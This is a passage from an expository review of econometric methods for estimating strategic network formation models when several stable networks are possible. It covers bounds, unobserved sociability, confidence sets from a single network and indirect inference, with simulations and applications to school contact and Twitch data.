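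### Methods that allow either sign

Thirty people can form 2⁴³⁵ different networks, so nobody can list all the stable ones. Sheng's 2020 method, which Gao and Li summarise, instead uses small parts of a network, such as the links among three or four students. It requires data on many independent networks, for instance from many schools, but links within a school can depend on one another in any way. As in the two-link example, the probability of a given pattern of links is at least the probability that only this pattern is possible, and at most the probability that it is possible at all. The estimate is the set of parameter values whose bounds contain the observed frequencies. The method's guarantee holds only as the number of networks grows.

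*Identifying Preferences in Networks with Bounded Degree* (De Paula, Richards-Shubik and Tamer, 2017) uses data on one large network. It assumes that nobody has more than a few links and that only nearby links affect a person's payoff. People can then occupy only a limited number of local positions, and the data show the share of people in each. Any candidate for the payoffs divides people into preference types, according to the positions in which they would keep all their links. The researcher checks whether these types can be assigned to positions so that the shares match the data and no two people would both gain from linking to each other. If no such assignment exists, the researcher rules out the candidate.

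For example, suppose nobody can have more than one friend, and half the population has one. If a candidate implies that 60% of people want a friend, at least 10% of the population must want one and have none. Two of them would become friends, so the candidate fails. A candidate that implies only 40% want a friend also fails, because some people would have friends they didn't want. When people can have several friends, there are many more positions and preference types, and more than one candidate may pass.

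*Strategic Network Formation with Many Agents* (Menzel, 2015) allows the value of a link to depend on how many links each of the two players has and on whether they share a neighbour. Each effect can raise or lower the link's value. Menzel lets the number of players grow, so that everyone has many possible partners and similar players have similar opportunities. A few averages then summarise everything a player needs to know about the rest of the network. These averages must be consistent with the choices they lead to, and more than one set may meet this condition.

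The output is how often people with given characteristics and positions link, which researchers can compare with the data. The approach allows distant links to depend strongly on each other, but it requires additional links to become costlier as the population grows, so that the network stays sparse. Gao and Li note that the version Menzel published in 2026 excludes statistics defined for a pair of people, such as their number of common friends.

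### Unobserved differences between people

Some people are more sociable than others, and researchers usually can't observe this. Two sociable people are likely to be friends and also to have friends in common, even if common friends don't matter to them. Gao, Li and Xu (2026), in *Tractable Identification of Strategic Network Formation Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, therefore let each person have an unobserved threshold Aᵢ, which is low for sociable people. Players i and j are linked if

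β·Zᵢⱼ + γ·Xᵢⱼ ≥ Aᵢ + Aⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

To remove the thresholds, they compare four people. Suppose Ana (1) is linked with Ben (2), and Carla (3) with Dev (4), but Ana is not linked with Dev, nor Ben with Carla. Each person then has one link and one missing link in the comparison. If we add up the conditions for the two links and subtract those for the two missing ones, all four thresholds cancel:

ε₁₂ + ε₃₄ − ε₁₄ − ε₂₃ < index₁₂ + index₃₄ − index₁₄ − index₂₃.

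The right-hand side still depends on common friends, and so on the shocks. Gao and colleagues handle this with a step they call bounding by c, where c is any fixed number. If the right-hand side is at most c, the combination of shocks on the left is below c. Among groups of four with given characteristics, the share that have both this pattern of links and a right-hand side of at most c is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the combined shocks are below c. The opposite pattern, with the links and the missing links exchanged, gives an upper limit on the same probability. This probability doesn't depend on anyone's observed characteristics, so a candidate for β and γ can be rejected if the lower limit from one kind of group exceeds the upper limit from another.

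This argument does not require γ to be positive or the stable network to be unique. However, the shares must be estimated from a single network, which works only if distant parts of the network are nearly independent. *A Weak Law for Moments of Pairwise Stable Networks* (Leung, 2015) gives conditions for this, and a key one limits how strong the interactions can be.

Suppose the surrounding links can add anything from 0 to 1 to a link's value. A link worth 0.2 without this addition always forms, and one worth −1.2 never does. Only links worth between −1 and 0 without it are undecided, meaning that whether they form depends on the other links. If each undecided link affects, on average, fewer than one other undecided link, chains of influence die out quickly. Stronger interactions leave more links undecided, so these chains can extend across the whole network.

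Gao and colleagues also show when one can recover β and γ exactly. They assume logistic shocks and consider groups of four in which Ana isn't linked with Carla and Ben isn't linked with Dev. None of the four can then be a common friend of two others in either pattern of links, so switching between the patterns doesn't change how many common friends any pair has. The log of the ratio of the two patterns' probabilities then equals the right-hand side above, and a standard logit regression can estimate β and γ.

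This result also requires that the shocks to the four links have no effect on links outside the group. The proposed estimator selects groups only by the two missing links, Ana–Carla and Ben–Dev. Researchers can't tell which groups fail the requirement and should be left out, because that depends on shocks they can't see.

Gao and colleagues test the bounds, but not this estimator, on one simulated network of 100 people. Instead of counting common friends, they use the Jaccard index, which is the number of common friends divided by the number of people who are friends with at least one of the two. The true γ is 4. Assuming logistic shocks, they find that the bounds get tighter as the observed characteristic takes more distinct values:

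| Distinct values of the characteristic | Values of γ that remain possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 24 |
| 9 | −26 to 18 |
| 15 | −5 to 19 |
| 21 | 4 to 11 |

Only the last range establishes that γ is positive. The test also favours the method, because β is fixed at its true value and the ranges don't account for sampling error. Gao and colleagues call the simulations preliminary, and they don't apply the method to real data.

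### Valid inference from one network of any size

Gao and Li leave out the unobserved thresholds, and in return they get results that hold for a single network of any size, with no limit on how strongly its links depend on each other. They apply bounding by c to one link at a time:

- If a link exists and its index is at most c, its shock is at most c.
- If a link is missing and its index is at least c, its shock is above c.

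For example, suppose 100 pairs of students have the same observed characteristics and, under some candidate values of β and γ, 70 of the pairs are linked although their index is 0 or less. At least 70 of the 100 shocks must then be 0 or less. If shocks are logistic, each has an even chance of being 0 or less, so 70 or more would be that low less than once in 10,000 samples. The candidate values are almost certainly wrong, whichever stable network the students reached.

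The full procedure makes this comparison for every group of pairs and many values of c. It then simulates shocks alone to see how large a discrepancy could arise by chance, and keeps every candidate whose discrepancy is no larger. The resulting confidence set contains the true values with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires the observed network to be stable and the shocks to be independent of each other and of the observed characteristics. A version for shocks with an unknown distribution compares groups of pairs with each other instead.

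In the simulations, links depend on the distance between two people's characteristics and on their common friends, with γ = 16. That sounds large, but Gao and Li divide the number of common friends by the number of other people, so in a network of 400 each common friend adds only 0.04 to the index. They simulate 500 networks of each size. The table gives the share of networks in which the confidence set shows that γ is positive, and the median width of its range for γ:

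| People | Sign found, logistic shocks | Width | Sign found, unknown distribution | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 48.3 | 42% | 72.0 |
| 400 | 100% | 24.9 | 67% | 53.9 |
| 3,200 | 100% | 7.8 | 98% | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 2.3 | 99.8% | 12.5 |

The 95% confidence sets contained the true γ in every simulated network, so they are wider than they need to be. Links are complements in all these simulations, and the simulated network is always the smallest stable one. The coverage guarantee also applies to substitutes and to interactions that change sign, but the simulations don't show how wide the sets would be in those cases.

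Gao and Li then study contacts among 327 high-school students who wore proximity sensors for a week. They count two students as linked if the sensors recorded them close together in at least two twenty-second intervals. The average pair has 2.1 common contacts. Each common contact adds between 0.045 and 0.370 to the index, after allowing for whether the two students are in different classes or different types of class.

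This range is wide. If an outsider could give ten more common contacts to a pair whose link has a probability of 5%, that probability would rise to about 8% at the lower end of the range and to about 68% at the upper end.

They also examine friendships among people who stream on Twitch, in six networks of different languages. The controls are each pair's popularity and whether their streams contain mature content. The number of common friends has a few extreme values, up to 1,432 for one German pair, so Gao and Li cap it at a level that at most about 5% of pairs exceed. Below the cap, each common friend adds the following to the index:

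| Language | People | Effect of a common friend |
|---|---|---|
| German | 9,498 | 0.350 to 2.250 |
| English | 7,126 | 0.650 to 8.475 |
| French | 6,549 | 0.225 to 1.825 |
| Spanish | 4,648 | 0.325 to 2.850 |
| Russian | 4,385 | 0.400 to 4.100 |
| Portuguese | 1,912 | 0.100 to 1.000 |

### Matching simple statistics

Li and Henry adapt a method called indirect inference. In its usual form, researchers calculate simple statistics from the data, such as regression coefficients, and look for parameter values that produce simulated data with the same statistics. The usual form fails when a simulation has several stable outcomes, because the statistics depend on which outcome the players reach.

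Li and Henry therefore ask whether any way of choosing among the stable outcomes could reproduce the statistics. In the example with two complements, the average number of links can be anything from 1.23 to 1.34. If the average in the data is 1.5, the best choice leaves a gap of 0.16. They reject a candidate if this smallest gap is larger than sampling error can explain.

With several statistics, there are too many ways of choosing among the stable outcomes to try them all. Instead, we can give each statistic a weight and, in every simulation, choose the stable outcome with the lowest weighted sum of differences from the data. If the average of these lowest sums is above zero, no way of choosing can match the data. The smallest gap is the highest such average over all weights whose squares add up to at most 1, and finding it this way is much easier.

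For networks, Li and Henry suggest statistics such as the numbers of links and triangles. Their method requires data on many independent networks. For each simulated set of shocks, it also requires finding all the stable networks, or at least the one with the lowest weighted difference. Limiting how many links each person can have makes these networks easier to find. The theory also assumes that every set of shocks allows at least one stable outcome, which excludes payoffs like those in Jackson and Watts's trading example.

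The paper uses networks only as an illustration. Its simulations concern firms deciding whether to enter a market. In each of 5,000 markets, up to 100 firms can enter, four of them large, and each entrant lowers the profits of the others. Testing one candidate set of parameter values takes about one to three seconds, and the test keeps the true parameters in 96.4% to 98.2% of simulated samples, against a target of 95%.

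The choice of statistics greatly affects the width of the confidence intervals. In simulated markets with 100 possible entrants, the true effect of competition from small firms is 4. If the regressions explain a firm's entry only by its own characteristics, or the number of small entrants only by the characteristics of small firms, the average confidence interval for this effect runs from 0.52 to 14.17. Adding the characteristics of rival firms narrows it to between 3.92 and 5.52. This is encouraging for estimating substitutes, but competition has the same sign in every simulated market. Stable outcomes could also be much harder to find in a network of 100 people, which has 4,950 possible links, than in a market with 100 entry decisions.

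### What the estimates say about common friends

Gao and Li's estimates for common friends or contacts are positive in the high school and in all six Twitch networks. This is stronger evidence than Miyauchi's, because Miyauchi's method assumes that links don't reduce each other's value.

The positive sign could still have another cause. Students who sit at the same table or belong to the same club are often close together, and so are their common contacts, whether or not anyone prefers to meet a friend's friends. These shared circumstances make the shocks within a group depend on each other. In additional simulations, Gao and Li find that such dependence makes the confidence sets miss the true value too often. Their model also omits unobserved sociability, which Gao, Li and Xu's method was designed to handle.

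If the positive sign is real, the connections model describes these networks poorly, because in that model a common friend makes a link less valuable.

None of the applications described here allows the effect of a common friend to change sign depending on the surrounding network. Gao and Li estimate one constant for each network, which could not show whether common friends make links more attractive in some parts of a network and less attractive in others.

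Their method does allow more flexible payoffs, because Xᵢⱼ can be any known function of the other links. The Jaccard index is an example in which the interaction between two links changes sign although γ is constant. Suppose Carla is the only friend of both Ana and Ben, and Ana considers becoming friends with Dev:

| | Index for Ana and Ben before | After Ana links with Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Ben isn't friends with Dev | 1/1 | 1/2 |
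| Ben is friends with Dev | 1/2 | 2/2 |

With γ = 4, Ana's link with Dev lowers the value of her link with Ben by 2 if Ben doesn't know Dev, and raises it by 2 if he does. Gao and colleagues use this index in their simulated network, but they chose it to measure shared friends and don't discuss the change of sign. Researchers could also set Xᵢⱼ equal to the benefit of a link in the connections model and test whether γ is positive. The confidence set would be valid, but without simulations of such payoffs we can't tell whether it would be narrow enough to be useful.
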